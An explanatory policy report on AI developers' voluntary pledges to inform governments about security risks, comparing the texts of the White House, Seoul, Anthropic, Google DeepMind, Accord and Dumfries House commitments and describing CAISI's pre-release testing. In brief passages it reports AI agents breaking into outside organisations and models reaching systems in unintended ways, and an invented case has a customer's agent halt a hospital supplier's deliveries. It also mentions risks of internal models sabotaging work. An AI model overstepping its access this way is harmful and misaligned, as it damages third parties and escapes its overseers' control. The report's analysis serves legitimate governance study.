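# AI developers' promises of regular contact with governments on security: what they say, how they are checked and where they fall short

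## What standing contact is and why both sides want it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Since 2023, such companies have made several rounds of public promises to governments about safety and security. Seven made promises to the White House in July 2023, sixteen did so at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. These commitments are voluntary, and no statute requires a company to make or keep them.

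The companies promised, among other things, to stay in touch with governments about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and models that behave in unintended ways. Standing contact is continuing communication on these subjects between a developer and a public body that does not depend on a particular event. Examples include a fortnightly call, a joint exercise and an official whom a company's security chief can ring at night.

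### Who can compel and who can only ask

Whether a company may decline to answer depends on who is asking. In the United States the main counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The office was renamed in autumn 2026, and NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. It works through voluntary agreements, such as those NIST announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing by an outside body before a model's release. NIST is not a regulator, and CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models and does research, but it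 is not a regulator either.

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to compel companies to comply. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can send a company a formal request for information with a deadline, and the company "shall supply the information requested". Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and under Article 93 the Commission can ask for a model to be withdrawn from the market. A company that ignores a request for information, or answers it misleadingly, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

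National cybersecurity agencies mostly deal with AI developers as partners. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps operators of power grids and other vital services defend their computers, runs a joint programme with industry that has held tabletop exercises on AI and cyberattacks. Data protection regulators have enforcement powers, but only over personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a national authority can order a company to supply information and can fine it, so a leak of users' conversations falls within its remit whether or not the AI Act covers it. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees only the EU's own institutions, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

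### Five kinds of contact

A company that claims to have "informed the government" could mean several quite different things.

No particular event triggers standing contact, and it has no fixed content, so the people on the call decide what to raise. It exists even where the law is strict. For example, SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* reports that the Commission expects developers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff.

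A notification is a single message telling a public body that something has happened, or that a model has crossed a stated level of capability. It can be very short and need not concern anything bad. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission when the computing power that goes into a model passes 10^25 operations, because the Act presumes that such a model is among the most capable. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the developer may use the same message to argue that its model is harmless.

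An incident report is a formal document about a harmful or dangerous event, with required contents and usually a deadline. In the AI Act, a "serious incident" is an event grave enough to require such a report.

Access for testing differs from all of these because the public body can test the model itself instead of relying on the company's description. Supervision goes further because the public body chooses the questions and the company is penalized for a false answer.

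An invented case shows why the difference matters. Calder, a fictional developer, speaks to officials at CAISI and UK AISI every two weeks. On one call, an engineer mentions that a half-trained model is surprisingly good at finding flaws in industrial software. No rule required the engineer to mention this, and nobody wrote it down. A month later the training run passes the EU threshold, and Calder sends the AI Office a notification that gives the computing power used but doesn't mention industrial software. CAISI then tests a near-final version for three weeks and finds that it can chain several flaws into a working attack. Calder adds safeguards and releases the model, including in Europe. In the spring, a customer's agent running on the model breaks into a hospital supplier's network and halts deliveries, and Calder files an incident report. The AI Office finds the explanation thin and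 sends a request for information about what Calder knew before release.

Calder did not have to disclose the engineer's observation until now, and it has to only if the request is broad enough to cover it. The AI Office had never heard of the observation because the officials on the call worked for other governments.

### What each side knows that the other does not

The basic argument for contact is that developers and governments each know things the other does not. Developers see a new capability first, often months before release. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, recalls that until about a year earlier governments would first hear of a powerful new model from the company's blog. This lack of information also affected legislation. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*,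 note that early drafts of the AI Act did not address general-purpose models at all.

Governments know things about attackers that no company can find out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists intelligence on foreign states that want to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), long experience of running secure sites, and classified data for testing whether a model helps with weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks on this basis. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) also points out that a company might break the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act if it tries to discover alone whether its model can work out nuclear secrets. Governments also have emergency powers that developers lack. A developer can switch off its own model, but it cannot require the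 firms that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or coordinate the agencies that look after power and water.

Secrecy is another reason for standing contact. O'Brien and colleagues write that defenders have time to prepare only while attackers don't know a capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Publishing the finding immediately removes the first protection. In their scenario, a developer discovers partway through training that a model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the government privately, CISA confirms the result, and agencies spend the next year using the model to find and patch weak points. A hostile state then builds a similar model but achieves very little with it.

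This story is invented, and its happy ending depends on the hostile state being a year behind. CSET is also wary of too much secrecy, because the public needs to know about frontier capabilities to respond to them, and governments that hide what they know invite mistrust abroad.

### Three proposals about what to share with whom

Researchers had worked out schemes for this before most of the current channels existed. They wrote while Executive Order 14110 was in force. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to give the Commerce Department certain test results.

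In April 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers share different information with different recipients. Only governments would receive details of how a company builds and deploys a model. Evidence of risks and harms, including near misses, and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own reports. To encourage companies to keep taking part in a voluntary version, they suggested that each pay a deposit and get it back by participating in good faith.

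Two months later, O'Brien and colleagues modeled a proposal on cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair before going public. They wanted Congress to set up a coordinating office to collect reports of "dual-use" capabilities, meaning those that could do serious harm as well as good, and pass them to whichever agency could act. They estimated that the office would cost about $8 million a year, with fifteen staff handling 100 to 1,000 reports. They also recommended what amounts to standing contact, with developers meeting federal agencies regularly and rehearsing crises with them.

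Belfield's paper of January 2025 proposed that companies disclose information earlier, before training starts. The disclosures would include the expected dates and computing power of the training run, a description of the data, the location of the computers, the expected level of capability, the security measures, and which teams will test the model and for how long. The paper's best idea is to check computing power, data, duration and expected capability against each other. The four should be consistent, because larger training runs produce better models in a fairly regular way. If they aren't, an official has a reason to ask the company why. Belfield also proposed that a company say publicly only whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the details to its home government.

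The three schemes disagree about how much governments should be told about the way a model is built. Kolt and colleagues would have governments receive its architecture and training methods. O'Brien and colleagues would keep both out of the reports, along with the training data, because spies could steal them from the government. Belfield wants a description of the data but does not ask for the architecture. The choice depends on what the contact is for. An agency that needs to defend hospitals against a capability can manage with a description of what the model does, but one that wants to predict the next model needs to know what goes into it, which makes the agency a more attractive target for thieves.

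### What the companies get out of it

Protection is the motive companies state most openly. CSET reports that they have asked the Trump administration to confront industrial espionage and to simplify their dealings with the national security agencies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, reports that US officials had briefed leading developers on threats to their security even before the promises of July 2023.

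Contact also brings early warning of policy, and sometimes leniency. In the first year of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the AI Office promised to treat companies that had signed its code of practice as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. By contrast, more than thirty of the office's first formal requests for information went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August.

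A larger benefit for developers is influence. CAISI helps industry write voluntary standards, and a court may later look to those standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. CAISI's mission also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A developer that talks to CAISI every week is therefore talking to both a tester and an ally, which helps to explain why companies sign up so readily. This dual role also raises the problem of regulatory capture, in which an agency drifts towards the interests of the industry it watches. Contact helps a company's reputation as well, because government testing gives the public better assurance than the company's own word.

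### Franker talk, or a substitute for rules

Supporters of informal contact argue that it is faster and more candid than compulsory reporting. An engineer can phone an official on the afternoon that a test goes wrong. A formal answer takes longer, and lawyers shape it. Advice in Mondaq, for example, is to put every reply to the AI Office through thorough internal review because mistakes can bring penalties. Kolt and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure of safety test results may also lead some developers to test less rigorously. O'Brien and colleagues also fear the opposite, that companies afraid of penalties will report everything and overwhelm the officials who must read it.

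These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has measured whether companies say more on a call than in a report. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, who described many reasons to keep quiet. Several, including leaks and damage to reputation, apply to a friendly call as much as to a statutory form. Candour presumably also depends on whether the listener can impose a fine, as the AI Office can. The Office still intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with developers, an official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

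The argument against standing contact is that it takes the place of rules that ought to exist. When the White House announced the promises of 2023, Ee and O'Brien could not tell whether the promises would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it, and doubted how much force they would have without legislation. A legislator who hears that companies and officials already speak every week would have less reason to pass a law, and the companies would go on choosing what to tell officials.

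Events in Europe in 2026 support this worry up to a point. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations that summer, both companies voluntarily published accounts. The AI Office judged the accounts insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents at all, but the office could still make formal requests when voluntary disclosure fell short.

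That suggests governments don't entirely have to choose between talking to developers and compelling them. The AI Act allows for a "structured dialogue" before a formal request, and a company has more reason to be forthcoming when it knows a formal request can follow. The objection is much stronger against CAISI, which can't compel better answers if a developer's are poor. The US government has begun to look at the matter. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October 2026, has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, and its remit includes a review of how companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

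## What the companies have promised, clause by clause

To find out whether a company has kept a promise to inform a government, an outsider needs to know whom the promise binds, which public body the company will tell, what it will say, what triggers the duty, how soon or how often the company must act, and what happens if it doesn't. A strict clause for Calder, the fictional developer, might read: "Calder will tell CAISI within 72 hours of any test in which a model breaks into industrial software, and will publish the date of each notice." An auditor with Calder's test records could quickly check whether the company had complied.

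The real promises are much vaguer. Some are joint pledges: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments of 2024, the Accord, and the Dumfries House Principles, which came from a meeting King Charles III called in September 2026. Others are in safety frameworks, in which developers publish which capabilities they treat as dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. The two that matter most here are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

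| Promise | Whom it binds | Who gets the information | What they get | Trigger | Timing | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven companies in July, eight more in September | "Governments", no agency named | Safety risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards | None | None | Nothing stated |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (no. VII) | Sixteen companies at the launch | Trusted actors, including home governments | Detail too sensitive to publish | The company withholds detail from the public | None | Nothing stated |
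| Anthropic's policy as of July 2025 | Anthropic | A relevant US government entity | That a model needs stronger protection | A model needs more than the second level of safeguards | None | Internal reporting by staff |
| Anthropic's policy as of July 2026 | Anthropic | "Policymakers" | Policy recommendations on biological and chemical threats | A model could replace rare weapons expertise | None | Internal reporting, yearly outside check of procedure |
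| Google DeepMind's framework, April 2026 | Google | "Appropriate government authorities" | "Relevant information" | The company judges that a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to the public | None | Yearly internal review |
| The Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | A committee of each company's own board | Reports from safety teams and auditors | None | Dates for setting up only | No penalty |
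| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and others | No particular body | Transparency in general | None | None | Unclear |

No promise in the table includes a deadline for telling a government anything.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies were already talking to the White House before they promised to do so. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies then requested and got another meeting, on cybersecurity threats, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial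 Intelligence Companies*.

One of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concerns information sharing. Its heading covers most of what a security official would want to hear about. Companies will "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about trust and safety risks, "dangerous or emergent capabilities", and attempts to circumvent safeguards.

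The text is weaker than its heading. Its only definite requirement is that companies "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and threats, but it does not have to. Governments appear in the last sentence, where the companies promise to engage closely with them, civil society and academia "as appropriate".

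A company could therefore keep this commitment by joining an industry association. Within a week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded one, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, who by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That agreement is probably the most concrete result of the 2023 clause. It lets developers warn each other about new ways of defeating safeguards, but it gives government officials no right to receive these warnings.

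When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* kept the clause but required sharing through the forum to be consistent with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". A company has far more control over its contracts than over privacy law. If a developer has promised a customer confidentiality, it can cite that promise as a reason not to disclose an incident on the customer's systems.

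The September text also changed which models the commitments covered. In July they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. That would have excluded nearly everything made by newcomers such as Adobe and IBM, so the September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. The change matters less for information sharing than for testing, because the limit applies only "where commitments mention particular models". The information-sharing clause mentions none, so on a plain reading it covers both old and new models.

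The wording of the 2023 promises leaves it unclear whether they are still in force. The companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but did not specify whose regulations. The EU AI Act now imposes duties on some of the same issues, so a company could argue that its promise has lapsed. An American official could answer that the promise stands because Congress has passed no such law.

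### Seoul and the home government

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 asked companies to publish safety frameworks. Commitment VII asks them to be open with the public about how they carry out these frameworks, unless this would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still give trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, the more detailed information they withhold from the public, as appropriate.

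Commitment VII improves on the 2023 White House clause in one respect, by tying contact with governments to a decision that leaves visible evidence. If a company publishes a safety report with a passage blacked out, an official in its home government can cite the commitment and ask to see the passage. Under the White House text, the official could only ask for closer engagement.

However, the choice of home governments considerably limits who would receive the information. The sixteen companies included Zhipu AI from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates as well as the large American developers. Under Commitment VII, each would share confidential information mainly with its own government. Britain, which hosted the summit jointly with South Korea, would have no particular claim to information from OpenAI about a model that British hospitals use, unless OpenAI chose to treat UK AISI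 as a trusted actor.

### Safety frameworks: one clause dropped, one still hedged

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, scored seven companies on incident reporting and government notifications. It found a clause on notifying governments in only two companies' safety frameworks, those of Anthropic, which "will notify", and Google DeepMind, which "aims to share". It found no such clause at OpenAI, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. It did not score Microsoft.

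The companies that left out a notification clause could easily have tied one to the thresholds already in their policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, the points at which a model becomes dangerous. They include OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Companies without a notification clause may still have contact with the government, and Microsoft and xAI, for instance, now have testing agreements with CAISI. But a testing agreement covers the models that a company submits, whereas a notification clause would apply whenever a model crossed the threshold.

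**Anthropic.** The promise that the institute scored, the firmest of its kind, was to notify a relevant US government entity if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, the company's second level of safeguards. Anthropic announces these levels publicly, so outsiders could at least tell when a notice was due. In May 2025, for example, it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level.

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, no longer contains that clause or any other promise to notify a government. The clause was most likely dropped in version 3.0, of February 2026, because the policy's change log describes that version as a comprehensive rewrite and mentions no removal of the clause in later versions. The closest remaining promise covers models that could stand in for the few experts able to design new biological or chemical weapons. For these models, Anthropic promises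 to identify the most worrying routes to an attack, develop policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share this work "with policymakers". Anthropic could keep that promise by sharing the work with a legislator's aide, and it would not have to share test results.

Anthropic now relies mostly on publication instead of private notice. It promises a public Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises an extra analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model used inside the company poses risks of sabotage or runaway AI research well above those it has already analysed in public. This is a real gain for governments, including those the old clause left out, because any of them can read the reports. The AI Office in Brussels, for example, would not have seen a private message to one US agency.

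Anthropic may redact details from the published report if they could help someone cause harm, but a defending agency often needs those details. At least 200 employees see the complete report. When Anthropic commissions a full outside review, the reviewers see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights prevent it from sharing. The policy does not give any government the same access. Anthropic covers its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents, so this omission does not excuse it from any report that a statute requires.

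**Google DeepMind.** The company still makes the hedged promise but no longer makes the firm one. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) aimed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" where this would help the development of safe AI. The April 2026 framework is almost the same, except that it now specifies "relevant information" and the purpose is the "safety of frontier AI".

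Several conditions must hold before Google DeepMind would contact an authority under this clause. The company must itself conclude that a model has reached a "critical capability level", its term for the point at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and that the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It must also think that telling an authority would make frontier AI safer, and it chooses which authority to tell. Even then, it only "aims" to share information. That information "may include" the model's characteristics, test results and plans for safeguards, subject to confidentiality and to considerations about proprietary information.

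The word "unmitigated" probably excludes the most useful cases. Suppose a model learns to break into water systems and Google trains it to refuse such requests. If Google judges the safeguards good enough, the clause does not apply, even though the agency that protects water systems would want to know that such a model exists and that rivals may soon build another. When Google decides whether a risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether other companies' models are just as capable and less well guarded. This makes it easier for Google to conclude that it has nothing to report when the market is already dangerous.

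An accident does not trigger the clause either. The framework mentions "reporting of incidents" in a passage on monitoring models after release, but does not name a recipient for the reports. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, credits it with stronger security standards but concludes that it still depends on internal judgment, with limited external accountability. The notification clause supports that criticism, because the company makes every decision that leads to a notice.

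### The Accord: reports that stop at the boardroom

The Accord came after a summer in which companies' models had broken into outside systems, and those incidents influenced its wording. Infosecurity Magazine links the language about models that hack or reach systems "in unintended ways" to disclosures by three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

The text, which the Free Press Journal quotes at length, has four layers. Companies are to run internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team is to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess the same things. An independent committee of the board of directors is "to oversee and receive reports" from the teams and the auditors.

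The reports go only to that committee. None of the four layers requires a company to tell the government anything, even when a model has hacked someone. The President signed the Accord along with the companies, but it does not give his administration a copy of the audit. The rest of the text contains a promise to meet regularly to set standards and a remark that it may one day make sense to turn the steps into law. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* confirms that the document designates no federal agency to supervise compliance and imposes no penalties.

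Even the companies' commitment to the four layers is open to dispute. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States points out that the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the layers. A government lawyer, the official says, would strike out both words because nobody could ever prove a breach. The agreements the official used to negotiate were legally required to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The official is right that the pact has no means of checking or enforcing the commitment, but is a little too harsh about the wording. Near the end, the signatories also state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it, which is a promise in the ordinary sense.

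Two months later, the administration set deadlines for these layers. After a meeting between the companies and the Super Intelligence Force on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that each signatory would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. SpaceX is now listed in place of xAI, which was on the September list.

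The last of the five promises has the weakest wording. The companies "will aim to have" the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement that Reuters quotes. Yet this committee is the only body that receives reports under the Accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline even if it hired a firm on 30 December and did not receive the findings until 2028.

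Press accounts differ on how binding these dates are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding deadlines", citing the news site Semafor, but also reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary, which fits better with the lack of any stated consequence. Still, the dates are an improvement on September, because on 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

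Some large companies have made no promise here. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the September meeting but did not sign the accord.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026. LaCasse lists it among the signatories with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Google. King Charles had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that arranges discussions between American and European leaders, then ran confidential talks on the text. Company representatives, officials and academics took part, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

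The ten principles include requirements that AI be "safe, honest and transparent by design", that humans remain in control of it, and that developers address its unintended consequences, including possible existential risks. These values go further than those in the Accord, whose four layers do not mention existential risk. But the principles promise very little about contact with governments. Transparency "by design" describes a product, and a company can build a transparent product without ever contacting an official.

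The organisers' aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). In the same article, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, says the remaining work includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring systems as they change, and being ready to step in when something goes wrong. A duty to notify would belong on that list. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

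### Who gets regular contact

In these pledges and frameworks, no company promises "regular" or "ongoing" contact with CAISI, UK AISI, the AI Office or any other named regulator. The companies do promise regular contact with others. In the Accord, they say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" with one another. Anthropic says it "will regularly brief" its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps to choose the company's board, on its models and their risks.

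Developers and governments can have more contact than the promises require. No clause required the meeting of 3 December, where developers and senior officials discussed recent discoveries in cryptography as well as the Accord. President Trump also ordered a separate voluntary scheme in June for the government to examine models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). But contact that no promise requires can stop without anyone breaking a promise. The meetings could end if the Super Intelligence Force lost interest or a company fell out with the administration.

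### What the loose words leave open

Calder's half-trained model, which was surprisingly good at finding flaws in industrial software, is a fair test of these clauses. Suppose Calder had signed all of them.

Under the White House text, Calder keeps its word by belonging to an industry forum, whether or not it mentions the model there. Under the Seoul text, it should give its home government the details it leaves out of its public report, but it can choose when. Under Google DeepMind's wording, it can add safeguards, decide that they have mitigated the risk and tell nobody. Under Anthropic's 2025 wording, it must notify some US agency if the model needs a higher level of safeguards, but it need not mention industrial software. Under the Accord, its board hears about the problem. Calder could keep all these promises without CISA, the agency that helps to defend power grids, learning anything.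 When an agent running on the model later breaks into the hospital supplier's network, no clause requires Calder to tell any public body, because the existing triggers all concern what a model can do or what a company publishes, not what a model has done.

Three phrases do most to weaken Calder's promise. "Aims to" turns a promise about conduct into a statement of intention. If Calder never shares anything, a critic would have to show that it never meant to, and Calder can always reply that the right occasion didn't arise. This also weakens the most plausible legal remedy. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive the public, could enforce the Accord's pledges. But it is much harder to show that a company lied about its aims than to show that it announced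 an auditor and never hired one.

"As appropriate" leaves open whether a company must share anything at all. None of the texts that use the phrase defines when sharing would be inappropriate, so the company decides, and it can share nothing and still comply as long as it considered that appropriate.

"Relevant entity" does not specify the recipient. This flexibility is sensible because an agency that understands viruses may be unable to help with a flaw in power-grid software. But Calder could satisfy the wording by telling one office, even if that office told no one else. An agency left out could not complain, because none is entitled to be told. Designating a single office to receive such notices, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024, would give the phrase a definite meaning.

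### The case for loose wording

Defenders of flexible wording have good evidence that precise promises about AI go out of date. Anthropic's change log contains many examples. The company once promised to spend a fixed share of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities during tests and to keep a sixfold safety buffer between tests. In 2024 it replaced both promises with general requirements because specific methods could become outdated. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since April 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". National Law Review similarly argues that regulations prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

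In July 2023 the United States had no government institute for testing AI models. It founded one later that year and has since renamed it, so a clause using the original name would now be out of date.

Another argument for hedged wording such as "aims to" is that it is at least truthful. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, the AI governance research centre GovAI considers it better to be open about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Strict wording may also lead companies to drop a commitment. Of the two notification clauses that existed in July 2025, the firm one has gone and the hedged one survives. Two cases prove little, though, and GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

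These arguments justify loose wording about what a company must report, but not about whom it must tell or how soon. Nobody in 2023 could have listed the capabilities that would matter in 2026, but a one-week deadline doesn't become obsolete when models improve. Anthropic's policy sets fixed deadlines alongside thresholds that the company keeps revising. When a full review takes place, the company has one week after submitting a Risk Report to its board to send it to outside reviewers. It has 30 days to publish an analysis of a newly dangerous internal model. A promise to tell "CAISI or its successor" within a week of any such finding would still apply if a new kind of model appeared or the agency changed its name again.

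## How contact runs in practice: testing agreements, early access and regular meetings

No developer has publicly promised regular contact with a named agency, but several give government testers access to their models before public release. In the United States, they do this under written agreements with CAISI.

### One model's route through CAISI

Calder, the fictional developer, still has its half-trained model that is surprisingly good at finding flaws in industrial software. Its case follows the procedure that NIST outlined in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

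The agreements support information-sharing as well as testing, so contact starts with calls in which Calder can tell CAISI, months ahead, when the model will be ready and what worries its engineers. If an engineer mentions the model's ability with industrial software, CAISI can line up the right specialists. Otherwise the testers have to discover that ability themselves.

Calder then gives the government a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, as developers often do. The finished product will refuse to help someone attack a water plant, so a tester who gets only refusals learns only how well the safeguards work. By testing the less restricted version, the government can find out what the model could do for a criminal who got around the safeguards or a spy who stole the weights. This version is also the most dangerous thing Calder owns, so the company has to trust the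 government's security before handing it over.

Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests. CAISI brings them together in the TRAINS Taskforce, a cross-government group of experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so specialists in grid defence could try Calder's model against weaknesses that Calder's staff are not cleared to know about.

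The evaluators regularly give feedback through the taskforce, and one stated purpose of the agreements is "voluntary product improvements". Calder learns that its model can chain several flaws into a working attack and decides for itself what to change, since CAISI cannot delay the release. NIST does not explain how a developer receives the results of a classified test. A company whose engineers lack security clearance may well get a less detailed account than the agencies keep.

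The agreements also cover assessment after release, which is useful because developers keep updating their models and customers use them in ways nobody tested. But NIST's outline includes no duty to report incidents. When an agent running on Calder's model breaks into the hospital supplier's network, CAISI can examine the model again, but it may have to learn about the break-in from the news.

### Five companies and more than forty evaluations

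OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign testing agreements, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the directives of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and President Trump's AI Action Plan. NIST has not said which terms changed. The arrangement survived a change of administration, unlike many Biden-era AI policies, and its purposes now include keeping the government informed about international competition in AI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements on 5 May 2026.

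By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count begins with the 2024 agreements. The total appears to combine tests before release with later assessments and other research, so it is unclear how many evaluations came early enough to affect a product. NIST also didn't report how often a developer changed anything as a result.

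Outsiders have had little chance to find out since. White House officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement while they completed a new executive order. In June, after President Trump signed the order, they told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally. Five months later it still had not resumed publication, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

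OpenAI has lobbied to protect CAISI. Its representatives talked to officials about the importance of preserving the office's powers, and the company asked policymakers to increase the office's funding. Companies do not usually lobby for the offices that test their products. OpenAI may value CAISI's help, or it may prefer a civilian office without enforcement powers to the security agencies that might take over.

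Meta has contact with the administration but no publicly announced testing agreement. It signed the Accord, and the White House invited it to a briefing on model reviews in August, but neither the 2024 nor the May 2026 agreements include it. Because CAISI's public work is suspended, Meta could have signed an agreement since then without the public knowing.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

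The order that interrupted CAISI's publishing followed a scare over Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. In April Anthropic limited it to about fifty approved partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. One partner, Mozilla, used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the Firefox browser, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). An attacker with the same model could have exploited those flaws.

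President Trump responded with an executive order that sorts AI models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order tells agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring this ability and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes, decides which models qualify. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* adds that the director does this with technology and cybersecurity officials from the White House, CISA and the Pentagon.

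The order also gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) lists the protections that come with access, including confidentiality, safeguards against insiders, and limits on how the government may use the model. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", a phrase that also gives companies wide discretion in their own promises.

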